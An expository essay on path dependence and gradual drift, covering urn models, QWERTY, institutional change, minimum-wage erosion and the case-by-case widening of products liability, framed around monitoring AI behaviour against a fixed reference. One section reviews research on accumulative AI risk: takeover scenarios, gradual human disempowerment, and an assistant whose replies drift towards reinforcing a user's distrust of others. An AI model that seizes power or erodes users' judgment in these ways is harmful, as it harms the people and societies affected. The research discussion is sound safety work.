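# Path dependence and gradual drift in law, language, institutions and software, and what they suggest for monitoring AI systems

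## What path dependence and gradual drift are

Gradual drift is a large change made up of small ones, none of which looks decisive when it happens. A legal doctrine can come to cover cases that the first judges to apply it would have excluded, and a program can lose the structure its designers gave it, without anyone being able to say when. A process of change is path dependent when its later states depend on the order or outcome of earlier steps, often because an early choice makes people more likely to stick with it. Drift and path dependence often occur together, and writers sometimes use one name for both, but either can occur without the other.

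### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose reviewers score successive versions of something, such as a contract form or an AI model, and react only when a new version's score differs from the last by more than 3 points. Twenty revisions follow, each changing the score by 2 points. If all twenty changes go in the same direction, the score moves 40 points without the reviewers ever reacting. If each change is as likely to go up as down, most of the movement cancels. The average of the squared total equals the sum of the squared steps, 20 × 4 = 80, and the square root of 80 is about 9. This root mean square is the usual measure of how far a random series of steps ends from where it began.

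Nine points is still three times the reviewers' limit. The total returns to zero only if ten revisions go up and ten go down, which happens about 18 times in 100. Otherwise the last version is at least 4 points from the first, and the reviewers miss a change they would have wanted to see, even though each revision was equally likely to go up or down. The gap between the two cases widens with more revisions, because a directed total grows with the number of steps and a random one only with its square root. After a hundred revisions, the directed total is 200 points and the random one is typically about 20. Even a slight lean matters. If 60 revisions in 100 go up, the average total after a hundred is 40 points, yet someone who looked at any ten of them would typically see six up and four down and suspect nothing.

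The reviewers' problem is a form of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then repeating the step often enough seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but the same reasoning fails for "not noticeably different from". If three successive versions score 70, 72 and 74, reviewers can correctly find no noticeable difference between each version and the next, yet miss the 4-point difference between the first and the third.

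Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in the heap argument. Some think there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Others think that being a heap comes in degrees, so each step of the argument is slightly less than true and the shortfalls add up. Reviewers with a numerical score don't need to settle this dispute, provided somebody kept the first version. Stepwise comparison checks each version only against the one before it, while cumulative comparison checks each version against a reference version, a fixed earlier state kept as the standard. In the directed case, cumulative comparison triggers an alert at the second revision.

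"Drift" also has narrower uses. In policy drift, a rule stays the same while circumstances change around it, so its effects change. Neutral drift is the random case from the arithmetic above, applied to copying. Chance changes how common each variant is, although nobody prefers any of them. When one variant is preferred or copied more readily, the process is called selection. Behavioural drift is change over time in how an AI model responds to the same inputs, whatever the cause. Gradual drift can also happen through layering, where people add new rules beside old ones until the additions dominate, and conversion, where they use an existing rule for a new purpose without rewriting it.

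### The Pólya urn

Path dependence usually involves steps that influence each other, whereas no revision in the arithmetic so far made another more likely. The simplest model of this influence is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. If the second draw is also red, the chance of red on the third is 3/4.

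Early draws matter most because they move the shares further and change the odds of every later draw. The first draw takes red from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33, whereas a draw from an urn of a hundred balls, half of them red, moves the share by about half a percentage point. Red has a 3 in 4 chance of holding the majority in the long run if the first draw is red, and a 15 in 16 chance if the first three are.

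Nothing pulls the urn back towards an even split, either. With two reds and a blue, the next draw raises red's share two times in three, and lowers it one time in three by twice as much, so on average the share does not change. It varies widely at first and settles as the urn fills, but nobody can predict where it will settle. Four draws from an urn that starts with one red and one blue show why. The chance of three reds and then a blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The chance of a blue and then three reds is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Page (2006) notes in *Path Dependence* that all orders with the same tally are equally likely. There are four orders with three reds and one blue, so that tally has a chance of 1/5. Four reds can come in only one order, with a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, which is also 1/5. Every tally from no reds to four is equally likely, and the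 same is true of every possible tally after four thousand draws. The urn is therefore as likely to end up 12 per cent red as 63 or 98 per cent, whereas a long run of coin tosses ends near half heads.

Early draws stop affecting the long-run outcome if the person instead adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn, a rule Page calls the Balancing Process. An early run of reds then makes blue more likely, and the urn approaches an even split, although each draw still depends on the draws before it. Page thinks scholars constantly blur this difference by showing that one event influenced the next and concluding, without the separate argument this requires, that history changed the final outcome.

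### Arthur's model of adoption

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer in equal numbers who arrive in random order and choose once. One type prefers A and the other prefers B, but both also gain from every earlier adoption of whatever they choose, because a technology improves with use. Each adoption of an option therefore makes the next adoption of it more attractive, a feedback that economists call increasing returns.

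Puffert, an economic historian who has studied railway gauges, gives a numerical version. Some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer B. Before anyone has adopted either, a buyer gets 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. At first all buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its larger bonus outweighs the 2 points by which some buyers prefer B, and they choose A as well. After that, every arrival adds to A's lead. The same happens for B if it gets that far ahead. One of the two must eventually happen (after 441 adoptions on average with these numbers), and which one depends on who happened to arrive early.

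Arthur compares this with diminishing returns, where a technology gets more expensive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once builders have used up the good dam sites. When one technology gets far ahead, buyers choose the other, and the market returns to a split that an observer could have predicted.

The simple urn can settle on any mixture, while Arthur's market ends with one technology taking all new buyers, because the feedback differs in strength. In the urn, the chance of drawing a colour equals its share. Arthur and two colleagues proved that if the advantage of being ahead is stronger than this and has no upper limit, one colour's share is certain to approach 100 per cent, though which colour is not fixed in advance.

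The technology that wins may not be the better one. In a second example from Arthur, chance plays no part and all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to a buyer at the start and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. Each makes the best choice at the time, but by the ninetieth adoption A is worth 19, and B would have been worth 31 if buyers had chosen it from the start.

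All this depends on conditions that may not hold. The bonus from adoption must be able to outgrow differences in taste. If it stopped at 1 point in the first example, half the buyers would keep choosing B indefinitely. Buyers must choose by present payoffs, not by what they expect later. B must have no owner who could sell it below cost at first and recover the money afterwards. The choice must also be hard to reverse.

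Page adds that adopting one option must also crowd out the other. He imagines five people who may buy typewriters with either of two keyboards, each of which becomes more valuable as more people own it. If nothing stops them from buying both, all five end up owning both, whatever the order of sales. Lock-in appears when buying one lowers the value of the other. So increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence, and Page uses other urn models to show that they are not necessary either. In his historical example, petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, but he thinks petrol's were so much larger in a mostly rural America that petrol cars would have won in nearly every rerun of history. That is an untestable guess, but his argument about increasing returns does not depend on it.

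### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the case that made path dependence famous. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard so that his machine's typebars would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s there were barely more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Meanwhile, rivals had built typewriters without typebars, which did not need Sholes's arrangement. Some of these had the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

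Touch typing emerged late in the 1880s, and teachers developed it on the Remington keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Because keys were cheap to rearrange and typists were expensive to retrain, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905. David names three causes: keyboards and typists' skills had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness; the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread; and the investment in learning was close to irreversible. He adds that the industry had settled on "the wrong system", citing US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

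That last claim attracted the most criticism. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the experiments behind it were unsound, and pointed to ergonomic studies which, as Puffert reports, gave the Dvorak keyboard an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most. The Navy study now looks especially unreliable because, according to Galbraith and Kay (2025) in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Lieutenant Commander Dvorak himself conducted it and wrote it up in 1944. A comparison of 20 typists for the US government, published in 1956, found no grounds for switching.

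Five years after their first attack, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided path dependence into three degrees, which they illustrated with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. If the two formats were equally good, settling on VHS did no harm. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when it was made. In the third degree, people fail to take a better option that is known and feasible. This would have happened if most buyers preferred Betamax but chose VHS because each was unaware that the others shared that preference. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are very common. They argue that only the third shows a market failing, and that it should be rare because a known and avoidable loss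 gives somebody a reason to organise a remedy. They read David's ten-day figure as a claim of third-degree path dependence.

Whether an arrangement counts as inefficient depends on which alternatives count as feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of getting everyone to move together among the costs of switching, so a bad arrangement that persists because coordination is expensive counts as efficient. Puffert finds this useful for deciding whether a government should step in, but much less useful for understanding how the arrangement came about. His counterexample is the small coal wagon, which British railways kept until the middle of the twentieth century. He cites an estimate that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, regulation protected them, and the railways would have saved little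 until most of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons were replaced only after the state had nationalised the coal and railway industries. They are a stronger example of costly persistence than the keyboard, but whether they count as third-degree depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, which nobody has worked out.

Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts but gave no evidence that any manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. He concedes their main point, that switching today would not pay, but cites one ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. Laboratory evidence also tends to support the sceptics. In 2009 experiments summarised in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of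 the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether market participants would stay with an inferior product and found no instance of it. Their result is evidence against lasting lock-in to inferior products, which is a narrower idea than path dependence.

Galbraith and Kay go further and deny that the keyboard is a case of path dependence at all. Sholes's typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars jammed when a typist struck them in succession. In the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, letters on neighbouring bars follow each other 146 times with QWERTY. With Dvorak's layout on the same machine the figure would be 2,358. This is good evidence that the layout was a careful solution to a real fault, which David had also said, with less precision. It does not explain why the layout outlived the fault. (Kay himself drew the opposite moral in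 earlier work: Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, called the evidence from his own search experiments strongly supportive of David's arguments.)

For the later period, Galbraith and Kay rely on two pieces of evidence. They find that the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples alternate between the hands more often on QWERTY than on Dvorak. They also point out that computer users can now remap their keys with a small program but almost never do. Fifteen letter combinations are weak evidence for a claim about efficiency. Remapping spares users the cost of a new machine, but they would still have to relearn how to type, which David thought was holding the system in place.

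The remaining case is more modest than the textbook story. The standard keyboard layout is still one fitted to a mechanism that Remington gave up in 1915, plausibly because typists and offices adapted to each other, though this is not proven. The layout may be somewhat worse than the alternatives, but nobody has shown that replacing it would be worth the trouble.

### Which events happened, and in what order

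Early draws from a Pólya urn matter most because an early red makes later reds more likely. But the chance of drawing red next depends only on how many balls of each color have been drawn, not on their order. Three reds and two blues leave four red balls and three blue in the urn, whatever the sequence.

Page distinguishes processes that depend only on which events happened from those that also depend on the order in which they happened. He calls the first kind "phat dependence", an anagram of "path", and reserves "path dependence" for the second. The broader definition, which requires only that earlier outcomes affect later ones, covers both. One of his examples is a jury whose members announce their views in turn. The order doesn't matter if each juror considers only how many have said guilty so far, but it does if a juror also gives weight to who spoke first.

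Page makes the order of draws matter by changing the number of balls added: one after the first draw, two after the second, then four, eight and so on. With three reds and two blues again, the sequence red, blue, red, red, blue leaves 14 red balls and 19 blue, so the next draw has a 42 per cent chance of being red. If the three reds come first and the two blues last, the urn holds 8 red and 25 blue, and the chance falls to 24 per cent. The latest draws affect the outcome most in this urn, so an outcome can depend on order without being decided by the earliest events. In another of Page's urns, the first draw matters most because it fixes the colour of about half of all the balls ever added.

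The distinction affects what records anyone studying such a process has to keep. A tally of past draws is a complete record for the simple urn but not for the doubling urn, where two investigators with identical tallies could make quite different forecasts and both be wrong. Page thinks most historians who say that history matters have the order of events in mind, while order has no effect in the model they usually borrow, the Pólya urn.

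### How the two ideas fit together

Path dependence is a poor explanation of continuing change. In Arthur's model, once A is far enough ahead, every buyer chooses A, and after that only the lead grows. Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, make this point against scholars of institutions who had applied the term to almost any slow development. They argue that "gradual" describes only the pace of a change, whereas path dependence is a cause, and its effect is deepening stability. The dispute is partly about terminology, and the economist Douglass North, whom they criticise, had his reasons for using the term more loosely. But if the feedback only holds things where they are, any further change has to come from changed circumstances, from people who want something different, or from chance errors in copying.

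Path dependence explains why the steps are hard to reverse. In the example of the twenty revisions, suppose users adapt to each new version, write instructions for it and build other things on top of it. Each revision is still a change of only 2 points, but undoing the third now means also undoing whatever relies on it, including some of the seventeen that followed. Going back gets harder with every version, even if the pressure that caused the changes is gone. Without that adaptation, the same 40 points of drift would be easy to reverse by restoring an old copy. The keyboard, by contrast, has hardly drifted in more than a century, although users have adapted to it heavily.

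## How institutions change while their rules appear to stay the same

The feedback that kept typists on one keyboard explains why an arrangement lasts, but it doesn't explain why many institutions that have lasted for centuries now do quite different work. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen start from the view that no institution lasts by itself. Rules distribute money and power, so some people always want to change them, and those who benefit have to keep defending them. Opponents who can't repeal a rule may still be able to change how it is applied, because no rule covers every situation, its drafters can't foresee the cases that will come up decades later, and other people usually apply it.

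Rules can leave a lot of room for interpretation. When the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, it kept the agency weak to get the law passed. The agency's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. According to Mahoney and Thelen, this produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

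### Four modes of change

Mahoney and Thelen sort gradual change into four modes, including displacement and layering. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as when people in China and Cuba leave state-run arrangements for market ones. Layering adds new rules to existing ones, as when a school system introduces vouchers. The neighbourhood schools stay, but the new option may gradually undermine them and the local funding they rely on.

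Policy drift, which Mahoney and Thelen call drift, helped Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stay in power. The party did not reallocate parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities, so each rural vote came to count for more. The YMCA changed through conversion, as new leaders over many years turned an organisation with a mainly religious mission into a general community organisation.

Which mode occurs depends, in this theory, on whether defenders of the existing rule can veto changes to it, and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it. Mahoney and Thelen combine the two conditions in a table:

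| | Little discretion in applying the rule | Much discretion in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders have strong veto powers** | Layering | Policy drift |
| **Defenders have weak veto powers** | Displacement | Conversion |

If defenders can block a rule's repeal and the rule leaves little room for interpretation, opponents have to add something new alongside it. Social democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary private ones. Conservatives hope the private pensions will grow relative to the public ones over time.

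When a rule's defenders can block its repeal but officials have discretion over enforcing it, enforcement can weaken while the rule stays on the books. In Kenya, swindlers exploited a new system of land documents by selling fake ones to people who trusted them. Politicians neglected the problem, and some offered to protect property in return for political support. The law of property stayed in place while the documents became less and less reliable.

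Conversion is more likely when a rule leaves room for discretion and veto powers are weak. In 1982 France's Socialist government passed laws meant to strengthen trade unions by giving workers more voice in each plant. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions became weaker. If there is neither discretion nor a strong veto, opponents can replace the rule outright.

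Mahoney and Thelen also match a type of person to each mode. Insurrectionaries attack a rule openly and want displacement. Subversives also want displacement but obey the rule in the meantime, and often work through layering. In Brazil, campaigners for locally run health care took positions inside the military regime's centralised system and built municipal services there, years before democracy returned. "Parasitic symbionts", such as the Kenyan swindlers, need the institution to survive but damage it by exploiting it. Opportunists have no fixed view of the rule and convert it when that suits them, but they usually use it as it is, which makes them allies of its defenders.

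### The House of Lords

The theory's main example of accumulated change is the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. It grew out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century. By the early nineteenth century its members inherited their seats, and it was central to British politics. The Labour Party began in 1900 with a commitment to abolish it, but never did so despite repeated chances during the twentieth century.

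Governments of three parties changed Britain's House of Lords piece by piece. In 1911 a Liberal government replaced its veto over most bills with a power to delay them. A Conservative government added peers appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers in 1999 (Mahoney and Thelen give the date as 2000). Citing an article in *The Economist*, Mahoney and Thelen report that by 2006 the old bastion of the aristocracy had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

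By their definitions, the creation of life peers is clearly layering, because new members joined the existing ones and nobody lost a seat. The 1999 act is closer to displacement, since it ended the rule that gave most hereditary peers their places. The chamber's change of purpose resembles conversion, although the new members probably contributed to that change as much as any reinterpretation of old rules did.

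The House of Lords example is better evidence that changes add up than that people fail to notice them. Each step was an act of Parliament, and the 1911 act followed two general elections and a threat to create hundreds of new peers, so few people at the time can have thought it minor. But no government ever held a vote on the whole change from hereditary chamber to defender of civil liberties.

### The US minimum wage

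The federal minimum wage in the United States is a purer case, because the rule hasn't changed. The last increase took effect in July 2009 and set the wage at $7.25 an hour. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, use it as a simple example of policy drift. The law doesn't tie the wage to prices, so the wage loses value as prices rise unless Congress changes the law.

The official consumer price index rose from 215.351 in July 2009 to 324.800 in September 2025, so the federal minimum wage of $7.25 lost about 34 per cent of its purchasing power. In September 2025 it bought what $4.81 had bought in July 2009, and it would have had to reach $10.93 to keep up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) reports that prices rose 0.6 per cent in September 2026 and 0.4 per cent in October, after seasonal adjustment. Those two increases took about another 7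 cents off the purchasing power of an hour's pay.

The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from July 2009 to September 2025, while consumer prices rose by about 0.2 per cent in an average month. On average, this took about a cent and a half a month off the value of an hour's pay. A worker would hardly notice that, and a politician could hardly campaign on it. But prices rise far more often than they fall, so the losses accumulate. Someone who compared each month only with the one before would see almost no change, even though the wage had lost a third of its purchasing power since July 2009.

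The minimum wage also exposes a weakness in the two-by-two table. Opponents of an increase have strong veto powers in Congress, but nobody has any discretion over what $7.25 means. Mahoney and Thelen predict layering for that combination, and many states did add higher minimum wages of their own. But policy drift happened too, as it did under Japan's election rules, which were also fairly precise. Discretion matters when policy drift comes from slack enforcement, as in Kenya, but it isn't needed when prices or populations change and everyone keeps applying the rule exactly as written.

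Hacker and colleagues give conditions that fit the minimum wage better. They argue that policy drift depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to its circumstances, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. The effects of a minimum wage fixed in dollars are very sensitive to inflation. The wage would have risen every year without a vote if Congress had linked it to a price index.

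### Why opponents find little to contest

Hacker and colleagues call policy drift and conversion "hidden faces of institutional change" in the subtitle of their chapter. People who want policy drift need only stop others from updating the rule. They can block a minimum wage increase by voting down a bill or by never scheduling a vote. If no vote is held, the public has no voting record to look up, and the politicians who blocked the increase can truthfully say that they changed nothing. Supporters of an increase have to draft a bill, assemble a majority and get past every point at which opponents could stop it, just to restore the purchasing power the minimum wage had in 2009.

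Responsibility is also hard to establish. Hacker and colleagues define policy drift as people deliberately holding a rule in place while its context shifts. An outsider who sees only that Congress passed nothing can't easily tell a deliberate block from a lack of interest.

Conversion turns an existing rule to a new purpose through a decision made somewhere less prominent than the legislature. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade, and turned the act against the unions. No legislator had to vote for an anti-union law. The rulings were public and the losing unions knew they had lost, so conversion is less hidden than policy drift. But a judge who applies an old statute appears to be following the law rather than making it.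 Opponents then have to win in court or find a majority for a new statute, which is harder than defeating a bill.

### Objections and replies

Institutional changes are easy to label afterwards. Rocco and Thurston (2013) object in *From metaphors to measures* that work on policy drift, conversion and layering had not produced clear empirical indicators, and they set out to identify observable ones. Without such indicators, two scholars can label the same history differently and neither can show that the other is wrong.

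Mahoney and Thelen offer a partial answer, because they define the modes by yes-or-no questions. They ask whether anyone removed the old rules, whether anyone introduced new ones, whether people neglected the old rules, and whether the effects or application of those rules changed. Anyone with the statute book can answer the first two questions. But policy drift and conversion differ only in the answer about neglect. If labour inspectors stop visiting small firms, they may be neglecting the law or deliberately reading it more narrowly, and the records could look the same either way.

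Changes in the minimum wage's real value are easy to measure because the law states an amount and a government agency publishes prices. For most institutions, researchers would first have to decide what to count, such as the share of antitrust cases brought against unions or the share of YMCA spending that goes to religious work, and then find records that go back far enough. Even with good records, they could disagree about how much change amounts to a transformation. Capoccia, in *When do institutions "bite"?*, points out that scholars often disagree about an institution's underlying logic, and that the argument then comes down to whether to emphasize what changed or what stayed the same.

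Capoccia's larger objection is that theories of gradual change portray institutions as too easy to change. If determined groups can always reinterpret a rule or build a coalition against it, the rule explains very little. He describes two ways institutions help their defenders resist change.

Laws can become hard to change by fixing the categories in which people think. When many connected laws sort people or conduct in the same way, reformers have to argue against something the public takes for granted, and judges and officials who depart from it risk their reputations. In West Germany after the Second World War, the constitution, the courts and the rules on parties, assemblies and public employment all separated legitimate politics from activity that threatened the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". That boundary survived a bitter controversy in the 1970s over the political vetting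 of civil servants. It also survived an attempt to ban the far-right NPD that began in 2001 and collapsed because the police had infiltrated the party with informers.

Capoccia argues that this kind of consistency is easier to measure than discretion. Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh, for instance, scored countries from 0 to 9 by checking whether they used ethnic categories in nine areas of policy, including censuses, identity cards and marriage law. But consistent categories don't rule out reinterpretation. In 2017 the German Constitutional Court refused a second request to ban the NPD. It kept the category of unconstitutional aims and found that the party's aims fell within it, but it now also required a party to have some prospect of achieving such aims before it could be banned. This requirement meant that the same constitutional text allowed fewer bans.

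Defenders can also resist reform by delaying it until public anger fades. During the 2000s, French politicians responded to several scandals over executive pay by calling for tighter rules, but the government repeatedly passed the matter to industry committees. By delaying, the companies avoided substantial compulsory limits. In the mid-1990s, when the press was paying unusual attention to the issue, the Dutch government wanted to reduce the protection of large shareholders. It negotiated with managers' associations for two years and reached a compromise close to their position. By then the press had lost interest, and lobbying stopped even the compromise from becoming law.

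Mahoney and Thelen's theory allows for resistance, since veto power is one of its two conditions and opportunists usually help the institution's defenders. Capoccia presents his argument as an addition to theories of gradual change and accepts that such change is common. The two views also overlap, as Capoccia notes. When people delay a reform, the rule stays the same, and if circumstances change in the meantime, the result is policy drift. An institution whose rules are very hard to amend can therefore still change a great deal in what it does.

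### Could AI change society in this way?

Several writers argue that AI could transform whole societies through small changes that accumulate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks of human extinction or irreversible decline. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue its goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

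She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Faked videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that have lost public trust can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

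Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic only partly supports her reply, because it disrupted economies everywhere and they recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting causes. She replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring, and she proposes simulations to validate and refine the hypothesis, but has no results from them yet. Her story also blurs the distinction it is meant to illustrate, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

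*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a final shock. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the government relied mainly on taxes on AI profits.

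Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. According to the economic version of the argument, if AI systems did most of the work, people would lose wages and, with them, much of their influence as customers. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and students would have less reason to train for jobs that machines might soon take. People might still grow richer in absolute terms while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

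Elections, property law and taxation could all keep their present form while losing the dependence on human work that made them responsive. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, much of this would be policy drift on a very large scale.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed this change might still fail to stop it, because they would have to act through the state, the market or public opinion, and pressure on each of these spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing regulation and opinion. They also argue that AI may not make people better off as earlier technology usually did, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other work to move into, while AI may compete with them in nearly all cognitive work. This second argument depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do and how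 widely firms will use it.

Capoccia's argument suggests a further objection, that existing institutions may keep governments responsive after the original reason for responsiveness has weakened. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one though its government now has a large income that doesn't come from taxing wages. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its people to work, but it counts against the idea that a government's behaviour simply follows its sources of revenue.

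In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety assessments tend to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect". In their example, a user repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time might approve them all. But over many sessions, the assistant adapts to the explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider any others.

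All three papers offer arguments about what could happen, not measurements of accumulated harm to a society. Some experiments have studied effects on individual users, with mixed results. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with flattering AI systems affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life social contact. They also cite a four-week trial that assigned people to different chatbot modes and types of conversation and found no significant effect of either. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but this may be because people who were already struggling used it more.

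The main objection Li and colleagues consider is that following users over time is expensive and could delay useful products. They reply that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product, so a tool for one isolated task would need far less study than a permanent personal adviser. Studying long histories also means keeping sensitive conversations, and they accept that a safety check could therefore create a new privacy risk.

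## How court doctrine moves from case to case

Legislators can let a rule drift by never voting on it. Judges have less control over their agenda, because litigants bring the disputes and most courts have to decide them. In common law countries such as England and the United States, those decisions also make law, because they serve as precedents for later cases.

A court can follow a precedent by applying its rule to the new facts. If the court ranks high enough, it can overrule the precedent and replace its rule. A court can also distinguish the precedent by accepting the old decision but limiting its scope, so that a different rule governs the new case. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, call distinguishing the more typical way for appeal courts to revise precedent.

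Following a precedent can change the law too. No two disputes have identical facts, so a judge has to decide which similarities matter, and a judge who accepts looser similarities extends the rule to more cases.

### From a jar of poison to a car wheel

In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), Edward Levi, a law professor who later became US attorney general, called this process reasoning by example. A judge notices a likeness between an old case and a new one, states a rule that would explain the old decision, and applies that rule to the new case. Each judge therefore restates the rule and may broaden it. Levi thought judges typically search for a phrase to define a legal category, use it for years to sort cases in or out, and finally drop it when it no longer fits the cases.

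His main example concerns what a manufacturer owes to people who bought the product from someone else. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected a claim by a mail-coach driver injured by a defective coach. The supplier had contracted with the Postmaster General, so under what lawyers call the privity rule it owed a duty of care to him and not to the driver.

New York's highest court made an exception in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). Mary Ann Thomas's doctor had prescribed extract of dandelion. According to the court's report, reprinted in CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law*, her husband bought a jar with that label from a local druggist, but it held belladonna, a deadly poison. The court held the dealer who had mislabelled it liable, although he had never dealt with the Thomases. It likened his mistake to carelessness that counts as manslaughter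 when somebody dies, because it put human life in imminent danger. The judges said the exception would not cover the builder of a defective wagon that overturned under somebody who had hired it from a later owner.

For thirty years the exception stayed narrow. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), the iron balance wheel of a circular saw burst and killed a man who had not bought it from the maker. The court found that the wheel was unlike poison, gunpowder and loaded rifles, which are harmful by nature. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and wrecked a neighbour's buildings. The court thought the boiler was more like the saw wheel than the poison, and ruled against the neighbour.

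*Devlin v. Smith* (1882) extended "dangerous" from things harmful by nature to things harmful when badly built. A contractor had built a ninety-foot scaffold for a painter, and it collapsed and killed one of the painter's workmen. The court held the contractor liable, reasoning that a badly built scaffold, like mislabelled poison, would probably kill or injure somebody. The court did not overrule the boiler case, although a badly built boiler is dangerous in the same way.

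After that, ordinary goods could qualify. In *Torgesen v. Schultz* (1908), the court let a woman sue over a bottle of aerated water that had burst and injured her eye, because there was evidence that the seller had not properly tested it for internal pressure. A year later, in *Statler v. Ray*, it held the maker of a restaurant coffee urn that had exploded liable. Like the scaffold, the urn was safe if made carefully but a serious danger to bystanders if not.

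Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer. One wheel, which Buick had bought from another firm, had spokes of defective wood. They crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that a manufacturer must carefully make any product that is reasonably certain to endanger life if negligently made, when it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without further tests. This duty applied whatever the contracts said. Buick objected that the exception for dangerous things had covered only poisons, explosives and weapons. Cardozo replied that whatever the rule had once been, "it has no longer that restricted meaning".

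By then the exception had displaced the privity rule, at least for physical injuries, because almost any product that can injure a user when badly made counts as dangerous in Cardozo's sense. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He went back to *Thomas v. Winchester*, the 1852 decision, with its remark about the wagon, and observed that at eight miles an hour a car with a bad wheel was no more dangerous than a carriage with one. Bartlett was making a cumulative comparison, with the 1852 decision as his reference version, while Cardozo could point to the more similar cases of the scaffold and the urn.

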